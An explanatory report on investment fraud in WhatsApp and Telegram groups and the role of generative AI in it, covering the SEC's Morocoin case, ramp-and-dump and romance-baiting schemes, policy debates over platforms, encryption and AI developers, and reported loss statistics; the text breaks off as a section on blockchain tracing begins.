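# Generative AI in investment fraud on encrypted messaging platforms

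## How investment scams use messaging apps and generative AI

An investment scam is a fraud that takes money for an investment that is fictitious, manipulated or never made. A common form begins with an advert or an unexpected message on social media and continues for weeks or months in a private chat on WhatsApp or Telegram. It ends when the victim sends money to a fake trading website or buys a share that the organisers are about to sell. Complaints about fake investment groups have risen sharply since autumn 2023, according to *Social Media 'Investment Group' Imposter Scams Continue to Rise*, an alert from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Scammers use generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, to write, to translate and to fake endorsements from famous investors, and they sometimes pretend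 to sell it.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text and can hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. A raw LLM only continues a piece of text. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and keep to a persona, as the romance-scam study *Love, Lies, and Language Models* explains (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025). A deepfake is video, audio or imagery made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. End-to-end encryption scrambles messages so that the devices in a conversation can read them but the platform cannot. WhatsApp uses it for personal one-to-one and group chats, while Telegram uses it only for calls and for an optional mode called secret chats.

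Both apps also distinguish groups from channels. Members of a group can talk to one another, and a Telegram group can have up to 200,000 members. In a channel, administrators broadcast one way to followers, and WhatsApp does not end-to-end encrypt channels by default. Groups have one advantage over channels for fraudsters, which is that newcomers see other people apparently making money. A Telegram group can also work much like a channel, since its administrators can stop ordinary members from posting and keep talking among themselves while everyone else watches.

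### The Morocoin case, from advert to loss

On 22 December 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued seven companies in Colorado, alleging that they had taken at least $14 million from American retail investors between January 2024 and January 2025. Four of the companies, AI Wealth, Lane Wealth, AI Investment Education Foundation and Zenith Asset Tech Foundation, ran investment clubs, which are chat groups that pose as communities of investors. The other three, Morocoin, Berge and Cirkor, ran what looked like cryptocurrency exchanges. The following account comes from the SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025), which gives only the SEC's side and was written before any court had weighed the evidence.

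The scheme started with social media adverts inviting people to join a club. The SEC alleges that some of the adverts carried deepfake videos of prominent financial professionals. People who responded joined a WhatsApp group, where a "professor" posted about the economy and particular stocks and an "assistant" dealt with members day to day. Both recommended trades that they said came from AI-generated "signals". Some participants posted screenshots of winning trades and praised the signals' accuracy. The SEC believes people working for the scheme posted at least some of these screenshots.

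Next the professor and the assistant turned the conversation to cryptocurrency and told members where to open an account. AI Wealth and Lane Wealth sent their members to Morocoin, AI Investment Education Foundation to Berge, and Zenith to Cirkor. The sites showed live prices, took orders and displayed balances that rose and fell, but the SEC alleges that no trades took place on them. A Berge agent sent investors the firm's genuine registrations as a money services business and as a Colorado company, though neither meant that anyone had vetted the firm. The scheme also advertised licences from the SEC and the National Futures Association that did not exist.

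Some victims wired dollars to the bank accounts of supposed "merchants", and some handed cash to a courier. Others sent cryptocurrency to unhosted wallets, which no exchange manages, so their owners don't have to prove their identity. The same amount then appeared in the victim's account on the site.

The heaviest losses came later, when the clubs recommended "security token offerings" to members whether they seemed to be winning or losing. The clubs likened these to a company's first sale of shares to the public. Each token had a supposed issuer with a website and a futuristic business, but none of the companies existed. NeuralNet was supposedly developing brain-computer interfaces, SatCommTech satellite communications and HumanBlock humanoid robots. The AI Wealth professor promised "a 0 risk advantage and 100% explosive profits!", and one investor watched a token he had bought at $2 climb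 past $16 on his screen. The platforms offered loans for buying more tokens, with the clubs as guarantors. They lent no money, but the loans shown on the site would later be treated as debts. One man, whom the AI Wealth assistant had urged to invest at least $1 million, believed that he had borrowed 214,619 units of Tether, a token pegged to the dollar, and came to believe that his stake had grown to about $28 million.

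When investors tried to withdraw, the platforms told those with loans to repay them first, using money from outside the account. The clubs added social pressure. The Lane Wealth assistant, for example, warned that the club would go bankrupt if members did not pay. In June 2024 Morocoin announced an SEC investigation that would freeze every account for about three years, and in January 2025 Berge and Cirkor posted near-identical notices. Investors had ten days to withdraw and could pay a fee to speed up the process. The SEC alleges that none of those who paid got their money. Eventually the platforms cut investors off.

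The SEC has so far traced losses of $7.4 million in cryptocurrency from 57 investors and $6.6 million in ordinary currency from 26. If nobody appears in both counts, the 83 victims lost an average of about $169,000 each; any overlap would make the average higher. According to the SEC, most of the money went to the token offerings and advance fees. AI Wealth and Lane Wealth had been running their groups since January 2024, and the first token offering in the complaint dates from May. A deepfake video may have first attracted a victim, but months of conversation could have passed between the advert and the largest payments.

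Other groups had used much the same method. In June 2026 the SEC (2026) announced a default judgment, which a court enters when defendants fail to contest a case, over a supposed crypto platform called NanoBit. The SEC had alleged that people posing as financial professionals built trust in WhatsApp groups, steered members to a platform where no transactions took place, and promoted fake coin offerings. The scheme ran from September 2023 to at least June 2024. The SEC's summary contains no mention of AI, though it is short and may leave things out. People with scripts could also have carried out nearly every step of the Morocoin scheme without AI.

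### Ramp-and-dump and romance baiting

In a ramp-and-dump, the organisers secretly control a large quantity of a real, low-priced stock, persuade club members to buy it over several weeks or months, and then sell their own holding at the higher price. By July 2025 complaints about the practice had risen at least 300 per cent on 2024, according to the FBI's *Fraudsters Target US Stock Investors through Investment Clubs* (2025). According to FINRA, the group's leaders usually start with a well-known, heavily traded share and move on to obscure ones, some of which may make money for a while. They then name the target stock and tell members which broker to use, how much to buy, and at what time and price. When the price collapses, they often promise to recover the losses if the victim transfers more money.

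The sums can be much larger than those in Morocoin. The Justice Department's *Hong Kong Businessman Indicted* (November 2025) describes a case in which fake advisers on WhatsApp allegedly promised returns of 300 to 500 per cent and full compensation for any loss. While group members bought a stock, foreign brokerage accounts sold as much as $211 million of it, and on 17 April 2024 its price fell by about 88 per cent. Another indictment alleges that people in China posed as American advisers on social media and messaging platforms to promote shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. The government has since secured the forfeiture of more than $200 million traceable to that scheme, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Department of Justice Announces Compensation Process for Victims*.

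Victims of a ramp-and-dump scam own real shares, so the organisers don't need a fake exchange or a withdrawal fee. They profit through the market instead, which requires many people to buy within a short period. The organisers use the group chat to coordinate these buyers.

Both frauds may nonetheless use the same paperwork. Guanhua Su, whom prosecutors charged in the $211 million case, allegedly helped create at least ten shell companies and filed false adviser forms for them with the SEC. One of the companies was AI Investment Education Foundation, the club that allegedly sent its members to Berge. The SEC sued separately over the foundation's form, alleging that the actual occupant of its stated Denver office did not know of the foundation. The SEC (2026) reported that it won a default judgment in April 2026.

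Romance baiting targets one person at a time. The scammer builds an emotional bond over weeks before seriously discussing money. The older name, "pig butchering", refers to fattening the victim first. *Victim as a Service* (2025), a paper on a system for engaging with scammers, reports that the practice emerged in China in early 2016. Gressel and colleagues, who avoid the older name as dehumanising, interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. They divide the scam into three stages, Hook, Line and Sinker.

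In the Hook, an operator sends a "wrong number" text or makes contact through a dating or social media profile. Within a few conversations the operator learns the person's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience, and the team drops anyone who looks unpromising. The operator is often a worker in a scam compound, a guarded site, typically in Southeast Asia, where many workers, some of them trafficked, run scams. In the Line, which can last for months, the operator writes frequently, posing as someone wealthy and self-made, and gradually introduces investing as a kind of mentoring. In the Sinker, a senior colleague takes over, brings the victim to a fraudulent platform, often allows a small real withdrawal, and then presses for larger sums. From there the scam closely resembles Morocoin, including the invented fees. The platform costs little. A trafficked worker from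 a compound in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, had heard that a replica trading site, including its source code, sold for a little over $200 on the Chinese marketplace Taobao.

One organisation may run several of these frauds. The Cambodian network described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) used ChatGPT to support investment, romance and gambling scams, and also impersonated law enforcement. FINRA has seen more reports of investment-group scammers writing to investors individually as well as in groups.

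Scammers move victims into private chats for different reasons in each variant. Romance scammers tell victims that the move is for privacy. Gressel and colleagues found that it begins the victim's isolation and takes the conversation out of reach of the social media platform's safeguards. A club like AI Wealth needs a private chat where its own people can pose as satisfied customers, because any stranger could post a warning under a public advert. The organisers of a ramp-and-dump have to tell many people which stock to buy, at what price and when, and posting those instructions publicly would alert regulators and other traders. FINRA has also received complaints from people whom scammers added to encrypted groups without any earlier contact.

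### Three meanings of "AI"

Scammers may use AI as a tool. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has described a WhatsApp group in which about half a dozen accounts appeared to discuss investments, with one posing as an expert and the rest as investors of varying confidence. The scammers had produced every line themselves and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. An investigator could tell from that block that the discussion was staged, though it would have looked like a lively group to a newcomer.

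It was less clear how widespread such use was when FINRA (2024) warned brokerage firms about it in October 2024. FINRA had already identified scammers using AI-made text, images and video. Its examples for text included a screenshot of ChatGPT answering a request for a sales script, which shows that ChatGPT can write one but not how many scammers had used it for this. FINRA was more tentative about the chats themselves. The messages had often contained poor grammar and odd phrases such as "Us stock market", and FINRA expected that AI tools might remove these clues "in the future". It also thought that scammers might already be using bots to pose as other investors, or would probably do so later.

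Scammers may also pretend to sell AI itself. The SEC's investor alert *Group Chats as a Gateway to Investment Scams* warns of group leaders who promote an "AI trading node" or an algorithm that picks stocks. This pitch does not require any AI, because a person can choose the stock, type the message and call it a signal.

Scammers also fake endorsements from well-known investors. They used to put genuine photographs of these investors in their adverts, and FINRA reproduced one such advert showing the fund manager Cathie Wood. By 2024 FINRA was also finding deepfake videos. Scammers use AI to make these videos, but at an earlier stage than when they use a language model in the chat, because the victim sees the deepfake in an advert on a public social media platform before any conversation begins.

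The SEC's allegations in Morocoin cover a fake AI product and faked endorsers, but not the use of an LLM to write the chats. The allegations about the product are better supported than those about the endorsers. Two of the clubs had "AI" in their names, all four promised AI signals, and the AI Wealth professor told members that his AI program valued SatCommTech, a company that did not exist, at $20 billion. The SEC also alleges that the clubs made false statements about the existence of the signal software. The complaint mentions deepfakes in only one sentence, about "some" of the adverts. It does not name the people impersonated, count the videos or identify a victim who joined because of one. The English in the chats is sometimes stilted, as in the line about explosive profits, but a human writer, a translation program or a language model could have produced it, and the SEC does not attribute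 it to any of them.

Press coverage has blurred these meanings. The cybersecurity news site The Record reported that the companies filled the chats with "AI-generated investment tips", but the SEC had alleged that the clubs falsely claimed the tips came from AI. The Record also wrote that "many" of the adverts used deepfakes, while the SEC had written "some". A victim who wrote "AI" on a complaint form could equally have meant the video in the advert or the trading software that never existed.

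## The main views on what AI changes and who should act

Researchers and AI developers agree that investment scammers use language models, but disagree about how much difference this makes. Some expect software to take over most of the conversation with victims. Others think AI has only sped up an old kind of fraud, whose success depends on reaching the right people and running a large organisation. A separate dispute concerns who should stop the scams. American state attorneys general have pressed the platforms, and several senators have turned to the AI developers. Digital rights groups want to prevent any solution that involves reading private messages.

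### Automation, or an old trade with new tools

Gressel and colleagues base their forecast of automation on how romance-baiting compounds divide the work. Most workers only start conversations and build trust, and they follow playbooks. In one Myanmar division that the researchers mapped, these workers made up 87 per cent of the staff. One trafficked worker recalled that "we just had to copy and paste", though the same worker also described long training in manipulation. Senior staff handle the final stage, so a syndicate could replace the junior workers with software without changing the rest of the business. Some syndicates already employ AI specialists who could build that software.

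Syndicates would have good reasons to try replacing their workers with AI models. A model can hold many conversations at once and in many languages, and it doesn't need a guarded building that police can raid. Based on a small experiment of their own, Gressel and colleagues also think a model can win more trust than a human operator. Insiders told them that the main obstacle was price, because trafficked labour still cost less than using a model through an API, which lets other software use the model. The researchers expect that to change as models get cheaper, police close compounds and syndicates copy successful rivals. But they expect the last stage of the scam to still need skilled people who can improvise when a victim resists.

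All of this is a forecast. Gressel and colleagues write of the "inevitability" of full automation, but none of their interviewees had reported a scam, or even a complete trust-building stage, that ran without human operators. Their evidence also comes from romance baiting, whereas an investment club needs many characters. They have no product to sell, but a European Research Council grant named "AGI-Safety" supports their research programme, and an imminent threat makes such research easier to justify.

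By contrast, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that most of the scammers whose accounts the company had banned used AI within their existing methods, chiefly to translate, write messages and produce social media content. Michael Flossman, who leads the company's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that OpenAI had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" across all the cases in the report, according to the television station WPTV.

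OpenAI gave its reasons more fully in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Scammers have to reach people before they can persuade them, and in the nineteenth century they did so by letter and telegram. OpenAI judged that the way a scam reaches its targets contributes significantly to its success, however much the scammers use AI. Its clearest example comes from political influence campaigns, where some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views and others from the same batch drew almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them probably explained much of the gap. Organisation matters as well. One scam centre, probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to draw up schedules and assign desks and dormitory places, so it evidently still had a large staff to manage.

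OpenAI sells the tool in question, and its account focuses on whoever controls the adverts and the messaging apps. It also sees only the activity of scammers it catches on its own service. It would not see a gang using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the gang's own computers. OpenAI acknowledges that its fragmentary evidence makes scams hard to compare.

One of OpenAI's own cases fits either view. In a Cambodian operation that OpenAI calls Date Bait, men who clicked on an advert met a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. They then received a mix of automated and human replies on Telegram until a human "mentor" began pressing them for money. OpenAI described the combination as unusual and thought targeted adverts had done much to attract the men. Gressel and colleagues could cite the same operation as the beginning of what they predict.

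Academics who don't sell AI models have also found modest effects. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and described the reality of cybercriminals' AI use as "prosaic". They compare cybercriminals to small start-ups with no research budget, which take up new technology piecemeal. Cybercriminals already have ready-made scripts and services, so a chatbot saves them little. Hughes and colleagues are critical of the AI industry's talk of catastrophic risk, and a finding of modest effects suits their argument. They also left out organised crime groups, which run the scam compounds, and they name some romance scams among the few areas where AI has had a noticeable impact.

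*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of the underground forum Dread, found that fraudsters there discuss AI mostly in connection with preparing a fraud, and hardly ever with carrying it out or extracting the money. But forum discussion is a poor measure of use, since people may not discuss a tool they use every day. In any case, Gressel and colleagues expect humans to keep handling the money, so this pattern does little to settle the disagreement.

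### The case for making platforms act

In June 2025, 42 state and territory attorneys general wrote to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, about adverts that draw people into fraudulent investment groups. Meta takes money for these adverts and can check them before anyone sees them. It also owns WhatsApp, where many of them lead. The attorneys general asked for stricter vetting of advertisers and more human review, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. If Meta could not manage that, they wrote, "it should just stop running investment advertisements as a category".

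The attorneys general had some direct knowledge of the problem, since an investigator from the New York attorney general's office had joined one of the fake groups, according to the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Joins Bipartisan Coalition*. Oklahoma's attorney general, Gentner Drummond, called Meta's methods of detecting the scams "clearly failing" in his office's *Drummond urges Meta to protect users from scam investment ads* (2025).

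In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam adverts. In *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office alleges that Meta helped advertisers design the adverts and aim them at vulnerable people, and that it let the adverts continue because it made money from them. The office cited a Reuters report that about 10 per cent of Meta's annual advertising revenue, or $16 billion, came from adverts for scams or restricted goods. If that is right, Meta has a large financial reason to move slowly, although it says publicly that it works hard to find and remove such adverts.

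The attorneys general have interests too. Most are elected, and Rhode Island is seeking penalties. An American company is also much easier to take to court than a syndicate in Cambodia. Their argument is strongest for victims who reached the scam through an advert, and weaker for those who answered a "wrong number" text or whom a stranger added to a group. A letter to Meta also doesn't address fraud on Telegram.

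### The case for leaving messages unreadable

Digital rights groups are more concerned with what platforms must not do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) holds that a secure messenger should let only the sender and intended recipients read a message or analyse its contents to infer what it is about. This rules out client-side scanning as well as breaking the encryption. Some governments have favoured such scanning, in which software on the phone checks messages while they are still readable and can report what it finds. Access Now considers it equivalent to a backdoor and argues that it gives attackers more ways in.

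Much of this argument developed in debate over a proposed European law on child sexual abuse material, and the two statements cited here are not about scams. The Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on 1 July Text* (2025) warned that compulsory scanning would create new security vulnerabilities. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, called the proposal a "mass surveillance free-for-all" (Whittaker, in *Germany must stand firmly against client-side scanning in the Chat Control proposal*).

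The objection also applies to scams, and in one respect it is stronger. Software can recognise a known abuse image by comparing it with a list, but a scam consists largely of friendly conversation and investment talk. Any detector would mistake some innocent chats for scams, and automatic reporting would expose those chats. In another respect, scams are easier to deal with. People who exchange abuse images may both want to hide them, but a scam victim would probably welcome a warning, which a phone can display without notifying anyone else.

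WhatsApp is trying this with Scam Alert, an optional feature that was in limited testing when Meta (2026) described it. A model on the phone checks messages from people outside the user's contacts. If it detects a possible scam, it shows a warning that the sender cannot see, and the user decides whether to block, report or carry on. WhatsApp receives no message content unless the user chooses to share it, but it collects anonymous totals of how many warnings appeared and how people responded. Meta also publishes the model so that outsiders can check that it looks only for scams. The design comes close to meeting EFF's standard because the result of the analysis stays with the recipient.

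Platforms also have other sources of information. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Outside Looking In* (2021) discusses ways to moderate encrypted services, including user reports and analysis of metadata, such as who contacted whom and when. Sceptics doubt that these are enough. The blunt version of their argument, published in Tech Policy Press, is that a platform cannot look for scams in messages it is unable to scan.

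The rights groups exist to defend privacy, and they do not have to answer to people who have lost their savings. Signal and WhatsApp both use privacy to attract users. Meta also benefits because it is hard to blame a company for ignoring messages it cannot read. These interests do not make the security argument wrong, but they give Meta a reason to prefer a debate about encryption to one about its adverts.

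### The case for making AI developers act

An AI developer may be able to read text that a messaging platform cannot. For example, the whole script of the staged WhatsApp group passed through OpenAI's systems. The developer can sometimes also see the instructions given to the model, which may reveal more than the messages.

Hassan and Hawley (2025), a Democratic and a Republican senator, wrote to AI companies including Anthropic and Google to press them on preventing scams. Anthropic's rules prohibit the use of its models for fraud, so the senators asked how it enforces them, including how many accounts it had banned, whether it checks users' identities, how it keeps banned users from returning and whether it restricts access from places known for scams. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) reports that Hassan put similar pressure on four voice-cloning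 companies in April 2026. Senator Gillibrand's office has published her view that AI companies "must include safeguards" against scams on older people.

Gressel and colleagues want developers to make models disclose that they are AI when asked. They also want detection that tracks a conversation over days for signs such as quick intimacy followed by talk of money. Filters that examine one message at a time will miss a scam whose individual messages are harmless.

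OpenAI accepts part of this. It says it looks for patterns of behaviour because many scammers' requests fall into a "gray zone", such as requests to translate a text or build a website, which could also come from an honest business. Hassan and Hawley recognised this difficulty and asked Anthropic how it tells fraudsters from honest businesses while respecting its users' privacy.

The senators are considering legislation and can use the answers to their letters to support it, but the letters focus on cloned voices and fake emails from government agencies rather than investment clubs. AI developers want to avoid liability and the expense of checking identities. They also like to publicise their successes, and OpenAI's reports on banned networks do this as well as warn the public.

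### Where the positions conflict

Many of these demands are compatible. Meta could vet every investment advert without reading private messages, which could satisfy both the attorneys general and EFF. Action by platforms can also help developers. OpenAI began investigating one Cambodian network after a tip from WhatsApp, and later passed information to other companies and the authorities. Both OpenAI and Gressel and colleagues want governments to pursue the organisations behind the scams. Gressel and colleagues add that trafficked workers should be protected from prosecution.

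The conflict between preventing fraud and protecting privacy would be sharpest if a law forced messaging platforms to inspect private chats and report what they found. The National Association of Attorneys General did not include this in its list of changes, all of which concerned adverts. AI developers face a milder version of the conflict, because monitoring scammers more closely also means closer monitoring of everyone else who asks a chatbot for a translation.

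Both accounts of AI can also be true, at different times or for different parts of a scam. OpenAI describes what it has caught so far, while Gressel and colleagues describe what they think the incentives will lead scammers to do. Software could take over the chatting while scammers still depend on adverts to find victims. Which account applies still matters for policy. If a scam's success depends on its distribution, controls on adverts should help whether or not the scammers use AI. If cheap models replace the workforce, action by developers matters more, but only while scammers rely on models that developers can monitor.

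### The questions that divide them

Seven questions of fact lie behind these disagreements.

- How much of the money lost involves AI? Hassan and Hawley cited the FBI's total for all reported cybercrime, which was $16.6 billion in 2024 and gives no indication of AI's share.
- Does a language model make victims more likely to pay, or does it only make the conversation cheaper? Gressel and colleagues expect both, while OpenAI emphasises efficiency.
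- What draws victims in? The attorneys general point to adverts that misuse famous investors' faces. A deepfake may work no better than an ordinary photograph, and some victims never see an advert.
- How far can software replace people? The answer depends partly on the price of a model compared with that of a trafficked worker, and partly on whether the final stage really needs a human being.
- How much does encryption hide? The case for leaving messages unreadable is easier to make if user reports, metadata and warnings on the phone catch most scams.
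- What can AI developers see? They have the scripts, but a translated sales pitch looks much like an honest one, and open-weight models are out of their sight.
- Do penalties deter anyone? Rhode Island is counting on them to change Meta's behaviour. Syndicates may be harder to frighten, since Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05 per cent of perpetrators are ever caught. They also think that raids on compounds could push the syndicates towards automation.

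## How much of the reported loss involves AI

In 2025 people told the FBI that they had lost $8.6 billion to investment fraud, and complaints that mentioned AI accounted for 7.3 per cent of that money. The underlying totals come from the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The percentage is the closest thing to an official estimate of AI's share, but it depends on victims mentioning AI in their complaints, and they have little way of knowing what software a scammer used.

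### The FBI's figures

IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. It labelled 22,364 of these complaints "AI Related", with losses of about $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for less than a fifth of the AI-related complaints but 71 per cent of the losses reported in them.

| Type of crime | AI-linked complaints | Share of complaints of that type | AI-linked losses | Share of losses of that type |
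|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| All types | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

In the investment row, AI-linked complaints account for $632,041,188 of the $8,648,617,756 in losses and 4,356 of the 72,984 complaints. These percentages are much higher than those for the other frauds in the table, which is odd if they reflect scammers' use of language models. Romance scams consist largely of conversation, so a model should be at least as useful in them, yet their victims mention AI less than half as often. One likely reason is that investment scammers often claim AI will make the money, which romance scammers have little reason to do. Deepfaked endorsements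 in adverts could also raise the investment figure. The FBI does not publish a breakdown that would separate these two effects. IC3 also gives each complaint only one crime type, so a case of romance baiting could be counted as either investment or romance fraud.

AI-linked investment complaints reported an average loss of about $145,000, compared with about $117,000 for other investment complaints. People who lose more may write longer accounts of what happened, which have more chances to mention AI, so the difference does not establish that AI makes a scam more lucrative.

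The FBI separately counted about 1,600 complaints about investment clubs, with losses of $160 million. Even if all of these complaints mentioned AI, about three-quarters of the AI-linked investment losses would have come from other schemes. But the club figure probably leaves out some clubs. The FBI lists the figure beside its warning about stock schemes, and it describes groups that steer people to fake cryptocurrency platforms under cryptocurrency investment fraud, a category with $7.2 billion in losses. A victim of a club like those in the Morocoin case could therefore be counted in that category.

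These figures also cannot show that AI's share is growing, because IC3 did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, according to the report's tables for people aged 60 and over.

### How a complaint gets the label

A victim describes the fraud on IC3's website. Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add descriptive data, such as the type of crime and an adjusted loss. IC3 can also attach descriptors, including "AI Related", which it defines as "Information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)." The definition does not specify whether an analyst or a software search finds the reference, and it does not require evidence that the scammer used AI.

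This matters most when a scammer claims to trade with AI. Taken literally, the FBI's definition of "AI Related" covers an AI trading program that never existed, because it requires only a reference to AI and makes no exception for fake products. A complaint that names the AI Wealth club would almost certainly get the label for the name alone. The FBI's general description of descriptors, as relating to the "medium or tool" behind a crime, might seem to exclude fake products, but the definition of "AI Related" is more specific.

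The FBI's commentary on the investment figures discusses AI only as a tool for scammers. It describes scammers who quickly generate thousands of conversations, each apparently different, and clubs that use AI-made videos and voices of trusted people. It does not report how many of the 4,356 complaints described either practice. The published definition gives no reason to leave out a complaint about a fake trading bot, though an analyst might do so in practice.

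### Why the figure may be too low

Loss reports can leave out AI use that victims had no way to detect. A newcomer to the staged WhatsApp group that OpenAI found could not have known that ChatGPT had translated its messages. If that person later complained to the FBI without mentioning AI, the loss would count as unrelated to AI. Victims would find it just as hard to detect a scammer's use of a model to plan shifts or write a website.

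The FBI similarly argues that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved, citing the gap between total investment losses of more than $8 billion and the $632 million linked to AI. This gap is weak evidence, because it would also exist if the scammers in the remaining cases had not used AI. OpenAI's case reports are better evidence that the count is incomplete, because they document scammers using a model in ways that victims could not notice.

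The FBI's definition of an AI-linked complaint does not ensure that the scammer used AI. Its total for AI-linked losses is therefore not necessarily a minimum, although the cybersecurity news site SecureWorld called it "a floor, not a ceiling".

### Why it may be too high

A complaint can mention AI because the scam claimed to sell it, because the victim suspected it, or because the victim asked a chatbot for advice. *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index*, from the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs (2026), reports that references to AI in scam reports had risen about 25-fold since 2022. When TRM Labs counted only reports in which AI was part of the scam, the rise was about 13-fold. The company estimates that about half of the increase came from victims who had used tools such as ChatGPT to investigate a scam they had already encountered.

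The narrower count still includes "AI-branded lures" alongside deepfakes and chatbots, so a fake trading bot with no AI behind it qualifies. TRM Labs calls its count a conservative floor because many victims never realise that a scammer used AI against them. As with the FBI's figure, that description doesn't account for the false AI products that raise the count.

TRM Labs found that 17 per cent of cryptocurrency scams with active websites claimed to sell AI products, making this the third most common type after foreign-exchange scams and fake exchanges. In the FBI's data, only 6 per cent of investment complaints mentioned AI. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first counts scams, some of which may have no victims, and the second counts complaints. Still, fake AI products are common enough that they could account for a large part of the FBI's AI-linked investment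 complaints, even if none of the scammers used a language model.

Removing every mistaken label could lower the share from 7.3 per cent to zero, while adding every loss in which a scammer used AI undetected could in principle raise it to 100 per cent. A serious undercount is therefore possible, but this range is not evidence of one. If nearly all scammers used an AI translation tool, the share would be close to 100 per cent, but AI would not necessarily have caused the losses, because many of the same victims might have paid a scammer who used a human translator.

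### What other agencies record

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, records where a scam began and counts WhatsApp as social media. People reported losing $1.1 billion in 2025 to investment scams that started on social media, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher than in 2020* (2026). That was more than half of the $2.1 billion in reported losses to all scams that began there.

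Facebook accounted for the largest losses, with WhatsApp and Instagram a distant second and third. This ranking probably understates WhatsApp's role, since a scam that starts with a Facebook advert and continues for months on WhatsApp is counted under Facebook. The FTC's total for all investment scams was $7.9 billion, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, so social media accounts for about 14 per cent of reported investment losses. The share could be higher, because some people do not tell the FTC how the scammer reached them.

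The FTC's yearly totals are a rough check on whether generative AI drove the growth. Losses to all scams that began on social media rose from $261 million in 2020 to $1.2 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022. Losses then rose to $2.1 billion by 2025. The dollar increase was about the same in the two years before ChatGPT as in the three years after it. These totals include shopping and romance scams, and losses might have levelled off sooner without AI, but the earlier rise shows that social media fraud could grow very quickly without chatbots.

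Australian losses to investment scams fell 11.4 per cent in 2025, to A$837.7 million, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026). Its breakdown by contact method groups mobile apps, websites and social media into a single "online" category, so it does not show losses through WhatsApp or Telegram separately. The centre lists several possible reasons why its Scamwatch service received fewer reports, including better blocking of calls and texts, and more sophisticated scams, some using AI, that people may find harder to recognise.

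In Singapore, scammers contacted victims through messaging platforms in 4,670 cases in the first half of 2025, down from 8,358 a year earlier, according to ScamShield's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025). WhatsApp and Telegram were the most common of these platforms, Fintech News Singapore reported. These cases include every kind of scam. Investment scams cost victims S$145.4 million over the same six months, or about S$53,915 each, according to MustShareNews' *Scam cases in S’pore drop by 26% in first half of 2025*, but that figure is not limited to messaging apps.

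The fall in cases on WhatsApp and Telegram held for the full year, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026). The police credited new measures, including requirements for designated platforms. Meanwhile, losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud reported to the FBI rose by 25 per cent. Scammers can use the same models against people in all three countries, so the different trends suggest that AI was not the only important influence. Platform rules, banking controls and scammers' choice of targets could all matter, and complaint totals are not enough to separate their effects.

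| Source | What the figure counts | Amount | Most relevant breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investment fraud reported to IC3 in 2025 | $8.649 billion | Complaints that mention AI |
| FTC | Investment scams that began on social media in 2025 | $1.1 billion | Platform where the scam began |
| National Anti-Scam Centre | Investment scams reported to five Australian bodies in 2025 | A$837.7 million | Broad contact method, with apps under "online" |
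| MustShareNews, reporting police figures | Investment scams in Singapore, January to June 2025 | S$145.4 million | Separate official figures for cases on messaging platforms |

### Why the totals cannot be added

An American who loses money through a WhatsApp group can complain to both the FBI and the FTC, and the loss would then appear in both totals. Australia's figures suggest how large such overlaps can be. The National Anti-Scam Centre combined investment losses from its own Scamwatch service, a police reporting site, a body set up by the banks, the financial regulator and a charity that supports victims. These added up to about A$1,069 million, from which the centre removed A$231.1 million as duplicates, partly by looking for reports with the same name and loss. Without that step, the total would have been 28 per cent too high.

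Some duplicates probably remain, because the banks' data lack the details needed to match every case with the police reports. The National Anti-Scam Centre could compare records from several organisations, but someone with only the published FBI and FTC totals cannot remove any overlap between them.

The figures also do not divide cleanly by country. FINRA has seen more complaints from victims outside the United States, and Australia's financial regulator received many reports from overseas victims about a single entity. The reporting periods differ too. Singapore's investment figure covers six months, and the FTC collected no reports during the 2025 government shutdown.

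Scaling these totals up for unreported losses would add another uncertainty. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8 per cent of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organisation. Australia's statistics bureau estimates that 71 per cent of scam victims notified an authority or heard from one. The two surveys measure different things, and neither provides a multiplier for investment losses. Victims may not report a scam because the loss is small, such as A$50 on a fake shopping site, or because they are too ashamed, for example after losing their savings in a romance scam.

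### What blockchain payments can reveal

Cryptocurrency transactions leave a public record on a blockchain, so investigators can study scammers without relying on what victims noticed. Chainalysis, which traces these payments, looked for scam operations that had sent money to Chinese vendors of AI tools. The vendors, many of them on Telegram, sold face-swapping software, deepfake technology and language models. Burns Koven (2026), the company's head of cyber threat intelligence, presented the results to a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*.

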